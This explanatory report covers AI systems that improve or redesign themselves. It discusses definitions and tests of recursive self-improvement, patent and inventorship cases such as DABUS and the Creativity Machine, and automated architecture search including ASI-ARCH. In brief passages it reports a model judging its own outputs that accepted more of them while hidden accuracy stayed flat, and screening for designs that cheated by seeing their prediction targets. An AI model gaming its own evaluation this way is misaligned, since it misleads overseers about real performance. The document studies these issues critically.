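# AI systems that redesign themselves: what has been reported and why it matters for safety

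## What does it mean for an AI system to improve itself?

Recursive self-improvement is the idea of an AI system that designs and builds a better AI system, which then does the same, and so on. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, defines the phrase this way and adds that it remained abstract and futuristic until recently. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described a machine able to design better machines. According to *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, humans drove every step of AI development for most of the field's history, and the company now hands a growing share of those steps to its own systems.

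"Self-improvement" alone is a much looser term. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that researchers use it for models that revise a draft answer, training on data that the model itself generated, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out AI research. The same term can therefore describe a chatbot that rereads its answer and a laboratory that no longer needs researchers, though the risks are very different. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which part of the system changed and how that affected the system's ability to change again.

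### The parts of a system and who changes them

When a software engineer asks a coding assistant to "fix the login bug", the assistant reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and returns the result. The assistant consists of a language model, which is a neural network that generates text, and ordinary software that runs around the model. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides this software into tools, context (the text assembled for each call to the model), memory, skills (packaged instructions for a kind of task) and the code that coordinates them. Researchers call this software a harness or a scaffold, and a plainer name is "agent code".

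Agent code is the easiest part of the system to change, because engineers write it and can rewrite a piece of it in an afternoon. If an assistant loads a whole file whenever it needs three lines, filling its limited context, a new tool that displays only the relevant lines would fix that. Engineers could also add a routine that drafts several repairs and ranks them before choosing one. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists both among the changes that one experimental coding agent made to its own program, while the language model inside stayed the same.

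The weights are the numbers inside the neural network that hold what it has learned. Engineers choose the data and the goal, and a training algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to billions of weights to reduce the error. For the coding assistant, this could mean a further round of training on bug fixes that passed their tests. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off between training the weights, which is slow and expensive but produces stable changes across many tasks, and editing the agent's code, which is quicker and easier to undo but more dependent on context.

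The architecture is the layout of the network, meaning which operations it performs, in what order, and how they connect. Researchers normally choose it before training starts. They might replace the operation that compares every word in a file to every other word with one that needs less computation. This would let the assistant take in a larger codebase, but they would usually have to retrain the network.

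An assistant's training recipe is the data and method used to train it. People decide which examples to include and what counts as success. For example, they might reward the assistant for passing hidden tests instead of tests it can see. Changing the recipe affects the next assistant but not the one already in use.

Hardware is the part the assistant is least able to change. Chip companies design the processors, and AI developers write "operators", the low-level routines that carry out a network's arithmetic on those processors. A faster operator would let the coding assistant produce the same answers sooner. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, includes a scale describing how this work could pass from people to AI. At the bottom, humans design, write and debug the operators while AI completes lines of code. In the middle, AI finds the bottlenecks and builds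 and checks specialised operators, but a human must approve consequential hardware-specific changes. At the top, AI looks for ways to develop operators and hardware together.

### Three tests for a reported case

Judging whether a system improved *itself* takes more than a list of the parts that changed. The answer depends mostly on whether the system that was changed is the same one that made the change, whether the change lasts, and whether it makes the next change better or easier.

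In ordinary training, an algorithm written by engineers adjusts the model's weights, so the system is not changing itself. In their survey, Ren and colleagues make the same point about two early landmarks, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 and Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959. Both got better with feedback, but their learning algorithms stayed fixed, so the survey classes them as advanced learning systems rather than self-improving ones.

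Tuning a different model isn't self-improvement either, even when an AI does the tuning. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes A-Evolve-Training, a system tasked with raising the scores of a language model with 30 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Over four rounds, it tried different training techniques and used the results to adjust later experiments. This modestly improved the language model, but not A-Evolve-Training itself. ASI-Evolve, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is harder to classify. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* describes a loop that creates variants of AI models, changes their training and data, and compares the results. These are also other models, but ASI-Evolve draws lessons from each experiment for use in later rounds, so it does accumulate something of its own.

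Some cases in between are harder to classify because it is unclear what made the change. Suppose the coding assistant generates and solves practice problems, and a standard algorithm then trains the assistant's weights on the solutions. Ren and colleagues count this as self-improvement because the system's own behaviour induced the update. They also include the more direct kind, in which an agent edits its own prompts, memory or tools. Zhou and colleagues sort cases by whether the agent itself, a separate "teacher", or both jointly form the update. A stricter definition could include only direct editing. Which definition a report uses matters less than whether it states which of these happened.

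It is usually easier to establish whether a change lasts. If the coding assistant runs the tests, sees a failure and corrects its patch, it has improved the patch but not itself, and it may make the same mistake tomorrow. If it writes in its memory that this project's tests need a running database, that note will still be there tomorrow. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for systems already in use. "Test-time scaling" spends more computation on an answer, through longer search or more checking, and typically leaves the system unchanged afterward. "Test-time learning" changes the system's state. The two can support each other, for example when the extra computation produces verified answers on which the model then trains.

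Whether one change helps with the next is the hardest of the three to check, and it is what gives "recursive" its meaning. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives an example of a process that looks recursive but stops producing gains. An optimising compiler (a program that translates other programs into efficient machine instructions) translates its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more the gain is zero. The compiler changed itself and kept every change, but it never got better at finding savings.

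Unlike a compiler, a coding assistant provides the same skill that its own improvement requires. An assistant that writes better code in general may well write better agent code for itself. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) proposes a swap test to check whether the "improver", the procedure that proposes changes, has itself got better. The first version of the assistant and, say, the ninth are given the same starting program and the same budget, and each produces an improved successor. The two successors are then tested on problems that played no part in choosing the changes. If the ninth version's successor does better, the improver has improved. A high score for the ninth version itself doesn't establish this, because the original improver might have reached the same score with the same number of attempts.

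Few studies directly test whether a system has become better at improving itself. Chen and colleagues read 114 studies in full, of which 90 describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Twenty-six of these claim a better improvement procedure. Twenty-three of the 26 report some related comparison, but only four compare earlier and later procedures from identical starting points on equal budgets. The other 22 claims could still be true, but the published comparisons don't show whether the gains came from a better procedure, a better starting point or a bigger budget. Scores can also be misleading. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, a model judging its own outputs accepted more and more of them while its accuracy on a hidden check stayed flat.

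| Case | Did the system change itself? | Does the change last? | Does it help with the next change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No, the engineers' algorithm did it | Yes | Not by itself |
| Correcting one answer | No, only the answer changed | No | No |
| Tuning a different model | No | Yes, in the other model | Only if the lessons return to the tuner |
| One edit to its own agent code | Yes | Yes | Unknown until someone tests it |
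| Recursive self-improvement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How the published definitions differ

Researchers disagree on how many of these conditions a system must meet to count as self-improving. Li and colleagues prefer the term "recursive self-design" and give it four criteria. The target AI system must be open to inspection and modification. An AI-driven process must propose the changes, rather than random variation or people writing patches. Results on an external task must influence which changes survive. The surviving versions must be able to serve as the starting point for later rounds. The changes do not have to be to the weights; changes to agent code also count if they materially change how the model works.

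They contrast recursive self-design with ordinary optimisation, in which a fixed search procedure Ω looks for a better setting x inside a design space D defined by people: xₜ₊₁ = Ω(xₜ; D). Recursive self-design changes S, the system that searches and acts: Sₜ₊₁ = Ψ(Sₜ, Rₜ, Cₜ), where R is the feedback and C is the set of constraints, such as human oversight and the isolated environment the system runs in. If the coding assistant only raised the number of times it retries a failed repair, that would therefore be weak evidence of self-design, while a new way of editing files would be stronger evidence.

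The four criteria set strict requirements for the change itself but require little of the version it produces. A surviving version must be usable as the next starting point, but it doesn't have to be better than its parent at making improvements.

Several surveys emphasise whether a system's changes to itself contribute to later improvements. Zhou and colleagues require that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised system both for later tasks and for later improvement. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) is stricter and reserves "recursive development" for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates. It classes an assistant that only adds notes to its memory as "persistent system adaptation". Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in a later survey also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, state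 that repeated optimisation does not establish recursive improvement, and find that systems have improved how they produce later updates only in limited settings.

Yampolskiy made a similar distinction in 2015, with three grades: self-modification, weak self-improvement, and strong or recursive self-improvement. Self-modification need not improve anything; some computer viruses, for example, rewrite themselves to avoid detection. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts these grades, classifies automated architecture search as weak because the search method stays fixed, and concludes that no deployed system has convincingly achieved strong self-improvement. This conclusion is compatible with the limited successes that Wu and colleagues report, because those came from research studies rather than deployed systems.

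The older term "seed AI" describes what a system is designed to do more than what it has been measured doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", wrote in 2007 of an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement", as quoted in Digital Trends' *DeepSeek readies the next AI disruption with self-improving models*. People would build the first version, which would then improve itself. Such a system would pass all three tests by design. The purest example is the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Developers instead trained today's language models for general use and only later found them useful for work on their successors.

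Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in his own name in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, makes a different distinction, between weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys of it, and railways carried the materials for further railways. In strong recursion, a technology can autonomously plan and carry out the development of its successor. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened. Ball says this is true even of people, who pass on knowledge but do not design better brains for their children. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion at the leading AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. He draws on this distinction in his policy position, which is that the law should keep humans in control of AI development but should not ban the use of AI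 to improve AI.

Ball and Yampolskiy use "weak" and "strong" differently. Yampolskiy's grades depend on whether the system doing the improving gets better at it, while Ball's depend on whether people are still needed. An architecture search that ran unsupervised for a year would still be weak by Yampolskiy's standard if its method never changed. A company whose engineers use each model to build the next one faster shows only weak recursion by Ball's standard, because it still needs the engineers, even if its gains compound for years.

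The same split explains why informed people can disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has already begun. Anthropic defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and says that this has not happened. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it as AI helping with its own research and development, which leads to better systems that help still more. According to the paper, full autonomy would make the process more explosive, but the definition doesn't require it. A company could therefore meet this looser definition years before it came close to meeting Anthropic's.

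### A scale with five levels

If people hand over the work of improving AI to machines gradually, a scale may be more useful than a definition. In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions proposed one in a preprint, *The Last AI Built by Humans*. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an AI at the first level only carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. At the second, it begins to choose how to upgrade itself. Further up, it determines what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after deployment. At the fifth, it continually refines the methods by which AI improves. At every level, an improvement must last beyond the current task and carry over to successor systems, so a chatbot correcting one reply doesn't qualify.

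On this scale, the coding assistant would start by running a training script that its makers wrote. Higher up, it would choose the training method, and higher still, it would detect that it handles databases badly and look for practice material. At the top, it would revise how it finds such weaknesses. The preprint gives no timetable, but its researchers expect progress to vary by field, with a fairly clear path in software engineering and a harder one in robotics and scientific discovery. They concede that the process becomes pointless if building and testing each successor costs more than the successor is worth.

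Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI generating ever better AIs by itself is "nonsense". He said self-improving programs have existed for decades in evolutionary computation, which breeds and selects candidate solutions, and in reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards. In his view, a system can't recursively improve itself unless it can also enhance its own training and hardware, and test the result exhaustively in the real world. He is right about the history, which is a useful check on claims of novelty, but his conditions are stricter than most of the definitions above. Wu and colleagues, for example, would count it as recursive improvement if an agent got better at rewriting its agent code while its weights and chips stayed fixed. Bentley's doubts are more convincing when applied to how far such a loop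 could get.

Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, had a milder reservation. She thought the scale could help developers and policymakers understand the technical challenges and the risks, but that it was not a practical road map. She added that because the scale describes a gradual handover of responsibility, there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans. A different scale, in *ZGCM-1*, supports her view. It grades operator design and the design of training software separately, so a project could score high on one and low on the other, which a single score for the whole system would hide.

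### Where the "self" begins and ends

All three tests assume that someone can identify the system that made the change. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) doubts that this is so easy and asks what exactly the "self" is. An AI company runs many copies of several models, alongside engineers who set the aims and evaluators who judge the results, so it is unclear which of these improves itself.

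Any improvement loop needs a signal that distinguishes good changes from bad ones, and something has to be able to revise that signal when it goes wrong. Salvaggio discusses a line from *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, that every such loop amounts to a claim that some signal can stand in for human judgment. In coding, the signal is often easy to get because tests pass or fail, but there is no comparable signal for choosing a research direction. Agents that are all instances of the same trained model also bring little variety to the problem, and Salvaggio compares a closed loop of them to a microphone held up to its own loudspeaker.

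One reply is that the loop need not fit inside a single model. *From AGI to ASI* uses "self" only to mean that the process refers back to itself, and treats "auto-improvement" as an equally good term. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop across a whole research and development system, which includes the processes that generate, evaluate, train and deploy successors, and may still include human researchers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise describes a loop that can run through AI agents, people, evaluators and infrastructure.

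When a coding assistant's makers arrange a training run for it, the run counts as self-improvement only if the system is defined to include the company, not just the assistant. But by that standard, software firms were improving themselves long before language models, because programmers have always used programs to write better programs. Under this broad definition, the system counts as changing itself almost automatically, and we still need to find out how much the AI contributes to each gain.

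*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses the term "closure" for a similar idea, roughly how far stronger AI research ability turns into progress on the next system. Closure can be high even with many people involved, if they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently, and low in a highly autonomous operation if its outputs fail evaluation, cannot run safely or never make it into the next system. This partly answers Salvaggio's objection, since people can supply the judgment that the models lack. But those people may also become a bottleneck, because human review may not keep up as the AI produces more work.

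## Has an AI system ever patented its own design?

As of October 2026, no known patent names an AI system as the inventor of its own architecture. Patent offices or courts have refused to recognize an AI as the inventor of any invention in the United States, the United Kingdom and most other places where someone has tried to name one. Patent law separates the inventor, who had the idea, from the owner, who holds the exclusive right to use it and is often a company. An AI system can't own a patent either, because it has no legal rights.

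The closest recent claim comes from Deepinvent, a San Francisco startup whose product drafts patents. The company calls its system the first AI to innovate on its own architecture and draft a patent on the result. Its founder, Marcus Weller, said on FUTR.tv's podcast *AI Patents Itself* that in December 2024 his team gave the system a description of how it worked and asked how it would improve itself. About eight minutes later, it proposed a method called "recursive evolutionary inference". Weller had spent eight months developing a similar idea in a handwritten notebook. His idea was to combine the system's best ideas with one another and add material from other fields in each round. He judged that the proposal matched about 85% of his notebook and improved on the rest. The system then drafted a patent application, which he filed.

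Weller also told the podcast's host that he had invented the concept himself and so still counts as its inventor. Austin Startups' *Deepinvent, Inc*, a company profile, gives the time as 30 minutes and attributes the notes to a team of scientists. Neither the profile nor the company's announcement gives a filing number, which an outsider would need to check what the application covers and whether an examiner accepted it. The match with the notebook is suggestive, but the people who described the system to itself were already working on this idea, and their description may have hinted at it. The match also doesn't show that a system rebuilt this way would work better.

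### The network that may have invented another network

The closest precedent is a much older claim about the Creativity Machine, which the American physicist Stephen Thaler developed in the early 1990s. It grew out of an experiment in which he trained a neural network on Christmas carols and then destroyed its connections a few at a time. At first the network produced the carols it had learned, but as the damage spread it began to produce new lines. Thaler wondered what would happen if he only disturbed the connections a little.

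The Creativity Machine has two networks. Thaler trained one on examples from some field, such as the structures of diamond and other very hard materials. Small random changes to its weights then made it produce combinations that were not among the examples. The second network, trained to recognise useful results, filtered this output. Thaler applied for a US patent on the device in October 1994 and received it, as US 5,659,666, in August 1997. A later patent, US 7,454,388, was issued in 2008. The abstract of its European counterpart, *Device for the autonomous bootstrapping of useful information* (European Patent Office, 2011), describes networks that keep training while the system runs, so that the filter's evaluations reinforce the more useful ideas. Both US patents name Thaler as the inventor, according to R&D World.

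Some of Thaler's supporters say the machine itself came up with his next patent. "Patent Number Two was invented by Patent Number One!" Rusty Miller, a government contractor, told a reporter in STLtoday's *Computer Creativity Machine simulates the human brain* (2004). The article describes the second patent as covering a self-training neural network. *IEI History*, a chronology from Thaler's company, Imagination Engines, dates that invention to March 1996 and identifies the first patent on it as US 5,845,271, issued in December 1998. Some versions of the claim may refer to a related patent, US 5,852,815, which Google Patents lists as *Neural network based prototyping system and method*, because US 5,845,271 describes prototyping as one use of self-training networks. But the newspaper's description and the company's chronology both fit US 5,845,271 better.

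US Patent 5,845,271, *Non-algorithmically implemented artificial neural networks and components thereof*, describes using one neural network to train another, instead of the usual separate algorithm. Both networks are built in a spreadsheet, with one cell for each weight and a formula for each neuron. The training network has four modules. One calculates how each neuron would respond to a tiny increase in its input, the next converts this into a rate of change, another computes the errors, and the last computes the corrections to the weights.

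The evidence that a machine invented this is thin. Miller did not witness the experiment and first read about Thaler in a magazine in 1998, two years later. The company's own page on the invention, Imagination Engines' *Self-Training Artificial Neural Network Object (STANNOs)*, says only that Thaler discovered it "with the assistance of a Creativity Machine". The patent describes the Creativity Machine as an earlier invention on which the new one builds, which is not the same as crediting the machine with the idea. The company also says that no human-invented mathematics was involved, yet the four modules in the patent carry out backpropagation, the standard training method that people had already developed. None of these accounts comes from an independent observer who saw what the machine produced in 1996.

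Even a detailed record of the Creativity Machine's output might not settle who the inventor was. Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, is the best-known advocate of recognising AI inventors. The Register (2016) reported that he argued in his article "I Think, Therefore I Invent" that AI systems had been making patentable inventions for more than 20 years, starting with the Creativity Machine. But in *Request for Comments on Patenting Artificial Intelligence Inventions*, a letter to the US patent office, Abbott (2019) accepts that a person can be the inventor if it takes human judgement to pick the solution out of many outputs, or inventive skill to understand it. That could easily apply to the Creativity Machine, which produces a stream of candidates, depending on how much of the selection its second network did. Patentology (2018), a patent blog, calls the belief that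 machine learning systems generate new outputs independently a "fundamental error" in Abbott's article, but accepts that some of their results may be patentable.

If Thaler's account is right, though, an AI system helped design its own successor. The company says a Creativity Machine can learn from its successes and failures if self-training networks replace its pre-trained ones. That is much closer to self-redesign than anything in the court cases that later made Thaler famous.

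### DABUS and the law of inventorship

Those cases concern DABUS, a later Thaler system whose name stands for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience". *World first patent applications filed for inventions generated solely by artificial intelligence* (Butler, 2019) describes many neural networks that form ideas by changing their connections to one another, and a second group of networks that reinforces ideas predicted to be novel and important. Thaler credits DABUS with two inventions. One is a food or drink container with a fractal wall, whose pits and bulges let containers lock together and improve grip and heat transfer. The other is a light that flashes in an unusual pattern, at about four pulses a second, to attract attention in an emergency. Neither is a design for an AI system, so winning every case would not have given an AI a patent on its own design.

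Thaler and Abbott's team filed both applications in the UK in 2018. According to The Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent* (2026), a summary by the group that runs the cases, the UK office found in a preliminary examination that both inventions were new, non-obvious and useful. The team then named DABUS as the inventor and Thaler as the owner, arguing that a person who owns a tree also owns its fruit. They later filed in 18 jurisdictions. An Australian judge accepted the argument in 2021, but a larger panel of the same court reversed his decision.

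| Where | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023 | The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which means a human |
| United Kingdom | The Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's appeal in December 2023, and a later attempt to name Thaler himself also failed | An inventor must be human, and owning a machine does not confer ownership of its inventions |
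| European Patent Office | The office refused to accept DABUS as inventor, and in February 2026 its Legal Board of Appeal upheld the refusal of a follow-up application that relied on naming a human | An AI system cannot be the named inventor |
| South Africa | The office granted a patent in 2021 with DABUS as inventor | The office checks formalities, not whether an invention is new |
| Germany | The highest civil court let the application proceed in 2024 with Thaler as inventor, and it went back to the patent office | The inventor must be human, but causing the invention is enough |
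| Switzerland | A federal court overturned the office's refusal in 2025 | The court's reasoning was similar to Germany's |

The German and Swiss decisions are the most useful to a company that wants to patent something an AI system produced, because they require a much smaller human contribution than US law does. The German wording names Thaler as the person who "prompted" DABUS to generate the invention. Thaler objects to this, and told R&D World that DABUS "is not a prompting system".

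The British courts never tested whether DABUS had invented anything. According to a later High Court judgment, The National Archives' *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*, they assumed that Thaler's factual claims were true. They then asked whether the law could recognise a machine as the inventor. Thaler lost on that question, but a win would not have shown that his account of the machine was accurate.

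The US ruling left open what happens when a person invents something with an AI system's help. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2026) describes two attempts by the US patent office to settle this. Guidance from February 2024 required at least one human to have contributed significantly to each claim in the patent, and allowed that the AI might have contributed as much as a human co-inventor would. The office withdrew that guidance in November 2025 and now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. It applies the ordinary test of "conception", which requires a human to have had a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention, so that only ordinary skill would be needed to put it into practice.

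The new guidance is simpler, but it doesn't clearly settle the hardest case, in which a language model proposes a new architecture for its successor and an engineer reads the proposal, tests it and applies for a patent. Mondaq's *When AI Generates The Idea* discusses a similar case in battery design and suggests that the engineer, who identified the problem and evaluated the solution, may still be the inventor. The Congressional Research Service is less sure, and finds the new guidance arguably less clear than the old when AI supplies some or all of the core idea. US law does not allow a patent on an invention that no human conceived.

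### Patents on software that improves itself

People can also patent software that is supposed to modify itself. US 12,293,169, *Self-creating, self-improving, and self-simulating artificial intelligence*, was granted in May 2025. It names a human inventor, Trevor E. Chandler, and belongs to Artificially Intelligent LLC of Thornton, Colorado. The abstract describes a script that receives an objective, looks for existing code with a similar purpose, and writes an alternative. The script then compares the outcomes of the two, inserts one into itself based on the comparison, and runs the result. For example, a script that needs to sort customer records might start from code that sorts invoices, write its own version, and keep whichever works better. If the software works as described, it modifies its own program, though that alone would not make it better at finding the next improvement.

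The grant doesn't show that the invention works. A patent examiner compares the written claims with earlier patents and publications to decide whether the invention is new and would not have been obvious to a specialist. The invention must also have a practical use, and the application must explain it well enough for a specialist to make it. For software, US examiners also apply a 2014 Supreme Court ruling that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. An examiner can apply all these tests to a document, and US law does not require inventors to have built their inventions. The examination includes nothing like the swap test for whether software has become better at improving itself.

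The wording of a patent is poor evidence of what a machine can do. Thaler's 1997 patent covers "the totally autonomous generation of new concepts, designs, music, processes, discovery, and problem solving", but its grant does not mean the US government had determined that a machine could do all of this. The word "self-improving" in a title is similarly poor evidence that a system can improve itself.

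### AI contributions that patents do not record

The lack of AI inventors on patents is equally weak evidence that AI systems have not helped design anything. Abbott told the US patent office in 2019 that there had been credible claims of AI-generated inventions for decades, and that applicants had patented such inventions without disclosing the AI's role. More recently, the biotech company Insilico Medicine publicly credited its AI platform with discovering a drug candidate but named only humans as inventors on the patent, as Stephen Ball (2026) notes in *Changing Strategies To Protect Your Autonomous AI's IP*.

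Naming only humans can be proper if they conceived the invention. But the list of inventors will look the same whether a researcher worked out a new architecture alone or approved one that a model had proposed. Abbott would rather name the AI, partly because claiming credit for a machine's work diminishes the achievements of people who invent things themselves. The present rules give a company reason to emphasise its employees' part in the work, or to keep a design secret if no employee can honestly claim to have conceived it. In the United States and Canada, misstating who invented something can be a crime.

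Publishing a design as research avoids the problem, because a paper can describe what the AI did without naming it as a legal inventor. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, published 105 network architectures produced by their automated research system, ASI-ARCH. Companies sometimes credit AI systems in their announcements too. OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Such papers and announcements can reveal contributions that a patent search would miss, but they usually come from the developers, and no patent examiner or court has checked them.

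## How do AI systems design new neural network architectures?

The 105 designs from ASI-ARCH came from an architecture search, a loop in which a program proposes a neural network design, trains it briefly, scores it, and uses the score to decide what to try next. Engineers ran such searches for years before language models could be used in them. The loop has changed little, but language models now propose many of the designs.

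Suppose engineers want a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They first define a space of possible designs, such as networks with ten layers, each of which can be one of three types and one of four widths. That gives 12 options per layer and about 62 billion possible networks, far too many to try. A proposer picks one. The engineers' software trains it for a few minutes, rather than the hours a finished network would get, and a scorer measures how many digits it identifies correctly in images not used in training. The search keeps the designs that score best, and the proposer alters or combines them to suggest new ones until the computing budget runs out.

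Short training runs reduce the computation a search needs, but they favour designs that learn quickly at the start over designs that would perform better after longer training. The scorer also biases the search towards designs that do well on what it measures. The search cannot find designs outside its search space.

### The "child AI" of 2017

In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used a neural network, called the "controller", to propose designs for other networks. The controller described each network one choice at a time. Ordinary training software then built and trained this "child network", and its accuracy served as the controller's reward. Reinforcement learning adjusted the controller's weights to make choices that had led to accurate child networks more likely.

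An automated search and Google's researchers each designed part of NASNet, a network for recognising images. The search worked out how to connect standard operations inside a small block, and the researchers decided how to stack copies of that block into a full network. News reports in 2017 called NASNet a "child" that Google's AI had built, and said it was better than anything made by people. It was a good image recogniser for its time, but it could not design a network, and the controller that found it kept the architecture its engineers had given it.

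Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) introduced ASI-ARCH in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. They criticize classic architecture search as prohibitively expensive and limited to building blocks that people had fixed in advance. A language model is less limited because it can write the code for a layer that nobody listed as an option. Coding agents such as Google's AlphaEvolve also write code to search for better algorithms. Classic search is still useful, though. Jeong (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, found that it usually improved results further by recombining parts across different slots of a network, which independent samples from a language model could not replicate. This held for three language models of differing ability.

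### How ASI-ARCH searched

ASI-ARCH searched for better forms of linear attention. In an ordinary Transformer, the design behind most chatbots, attention compares every word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention instead reads from a fixed-size memory that it updates with each word, so doubling the length only doubles the work. A fixed-size memory can't hold everything, so much of the research concerns what to write into it and what to erase. ASI-ARCH started from DeltaNet, a human design that compares each new item with what its memory already predicts and writes in only the correction.

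The designers were agents running on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. An agent called the Researcher took one design at random from the ten best so far and read summaries of four others ranked between 11th and 50th. It then wrote a rationale for a change and the code to implement it. Another model compared the rationale with the five most similar earlier ones and rejected near-duplicates. A further check screened for common cheats and mistakes, such as a layer that gave the network access to the words it was supposed to predict.

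An Engineer agent trained the design. If the code crashed, the agent received the error log and had to fix the code itself. Monitoring software stopped runs that took two or three times as long as similar runs. An Analyst agent then compared the result with those of the design's parent and siblings to work out which change had helped. It also searched a library of lessons from nearly 100 human-written papers for ways to fix any problems, then sent its report to the Researcher for use in later rounds.

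The formula for choosing survivors was:

fitness = ⅓ [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement in test scores) + judge's rating]

Loss measures how badly the network predicts the next word. The function σ magnifies small differences and caps large ones, so that one extreme result can't dominate the search. The judge was another language model, which rated each design for originality, complexity and efficiency on a scale from 1 to 10, with DeltaNet set at 5 and Gated DeltaNet, a later human refinement, at 10. This rating made up a third of the fitness score. Liu, Nan and colleagues added it so that the search wouldn't optimize only for quantitative results, but it also meant that a design could survive partly because a language model rated it highly.

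ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments on networks with about 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet on both loss and test scores. If the new designs had only been as good as DeltaNet, no more than about half should have beaten it on both, so many were probably better at this size, unless DeltaNet had an unlucky run. A second stage used larger candidates with 340 million parameters. Each stage took roughly 10,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI processor running for an hour).

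The number of designs tested at the larger size depends on the version of the paper. The first version, from July 2025, describes about 400 designs, of which 106 were "state of the art". The revised version, retitled *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, reports 105 state-of-the-art designs, and a Russian press article, *ИИ самостоятельно разработал 105 архитектур нейросетей* ("AI independently developed 105 neural network architectures"), puts the number scaled up at about 150. The difference affects how effective the search appears, because 105 successes out of 150 is a far better rate than 106 out of 400. According to the newsletter AI Central, the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) accepted the paper in 2026.

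"State of the art" here means better than human-designed linear attention of the same size after the same short training, not better than the networks in commercial chatbots. Five of the designs reached a final trial at 1.3 billion parameters, where the best averaged 0.97 points more than DeltaNet. Mamba2, a human design from a related family, averaged 0.34 more. All five new designs trained more slowly and used more memory than DeltaNet, so their lead might have been smaller if DeltaNet had received the same amount of computation.

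The winning designs are similar. Each sends information along several routes, for example one for nearby words and one for the long-term memory, and adds a gate that controls how much of each to use. The best, FusionGatedFIRNet, gives each route its own gate, so using more of one doesn't require using less of another. These ideas are sensible but mostly recombine known parts. In a breakdown of where the 105 designs came from, 6.6% is attributed to original ideas, 44.8% to the system's own experience, and the rest to the library of human papers. This makes it hard to accept the comparison in the paper's first version with Move 37, the move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol that surprised professional Go players.

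The same version claims a "scaling law for scientific discovery" because the number of successful designs rose in a straight line with computing time. But any search with a steady success rate produces a straight line, even one that picks at random from a well-chosen set of possible designs. The line suggests that ASI-ARCH hadn't run out of passable designs. It doesn't show whether the later ones were better, or whether twice the computation would have found one good enough to matter.

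### How luck picks winners

When a search tests many designs, one will stand out by chance even if none is better than the others. Suppose all 1,773 designs were equally good, and each score had a random error with standard deviation s (the typical size of the error). The best design would then appear to be about 3.4s better than the average. With only 100 designs, it would appear to be about 2.5s better, so a longer search tends to produce a higher top score even when the designs are no better.

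At the 20-million-parameter stage, each test used 500 questions. On an average of seven such tests, the choice of questions alone would produce an error of roughly 0.8 points, so the luckiest of 1,773 equally good designs would appear to lead by about 2.7 points. That lead could be smaller, because designs tested on the same questions share some of the error, or larger, because training also varies randomly. Among the published designs, HyenaMAFR scored highest at this size, 4.09 points above Gated DeltaNet, but its lead fell to 1.28 points when the team retrained it at 340 million parameters. OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter, which had led Gated DeltaNet by 0.43 points at the smaller size, scored highest at the larger one.

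Fresh tests correct for this because a design that won only by happening to suit one set of questions will, on average, score at its true level on an independent set. Retraining at a larger size also corrects for some of the luck, but not for tests that happen to suit the design. Liu, Nan and colleagues therefore added six tests to the final trial that had played no part in the search. The table gives each design's lead over DeltaNet in points, calculated from the published scores.

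| Design (1.3 billion parameters) | Eight tests used in the search | Six new tests | All fourteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| FusionGatedFIRNet | +1.52 | +0.25 | +0.97 |
| HierGateNet | +0.83 | +0.66 | +0.75 |
| ContentSharpRouter | +0.68 | +0.45 | +0.57 |
| PathGateFusionNet | +0.86 | −0.11 | +0.44 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | −0.02 | +0.19 | +0.07 |
| Mamba2 (human) | +0.71 | −0.13 | +0.34 |
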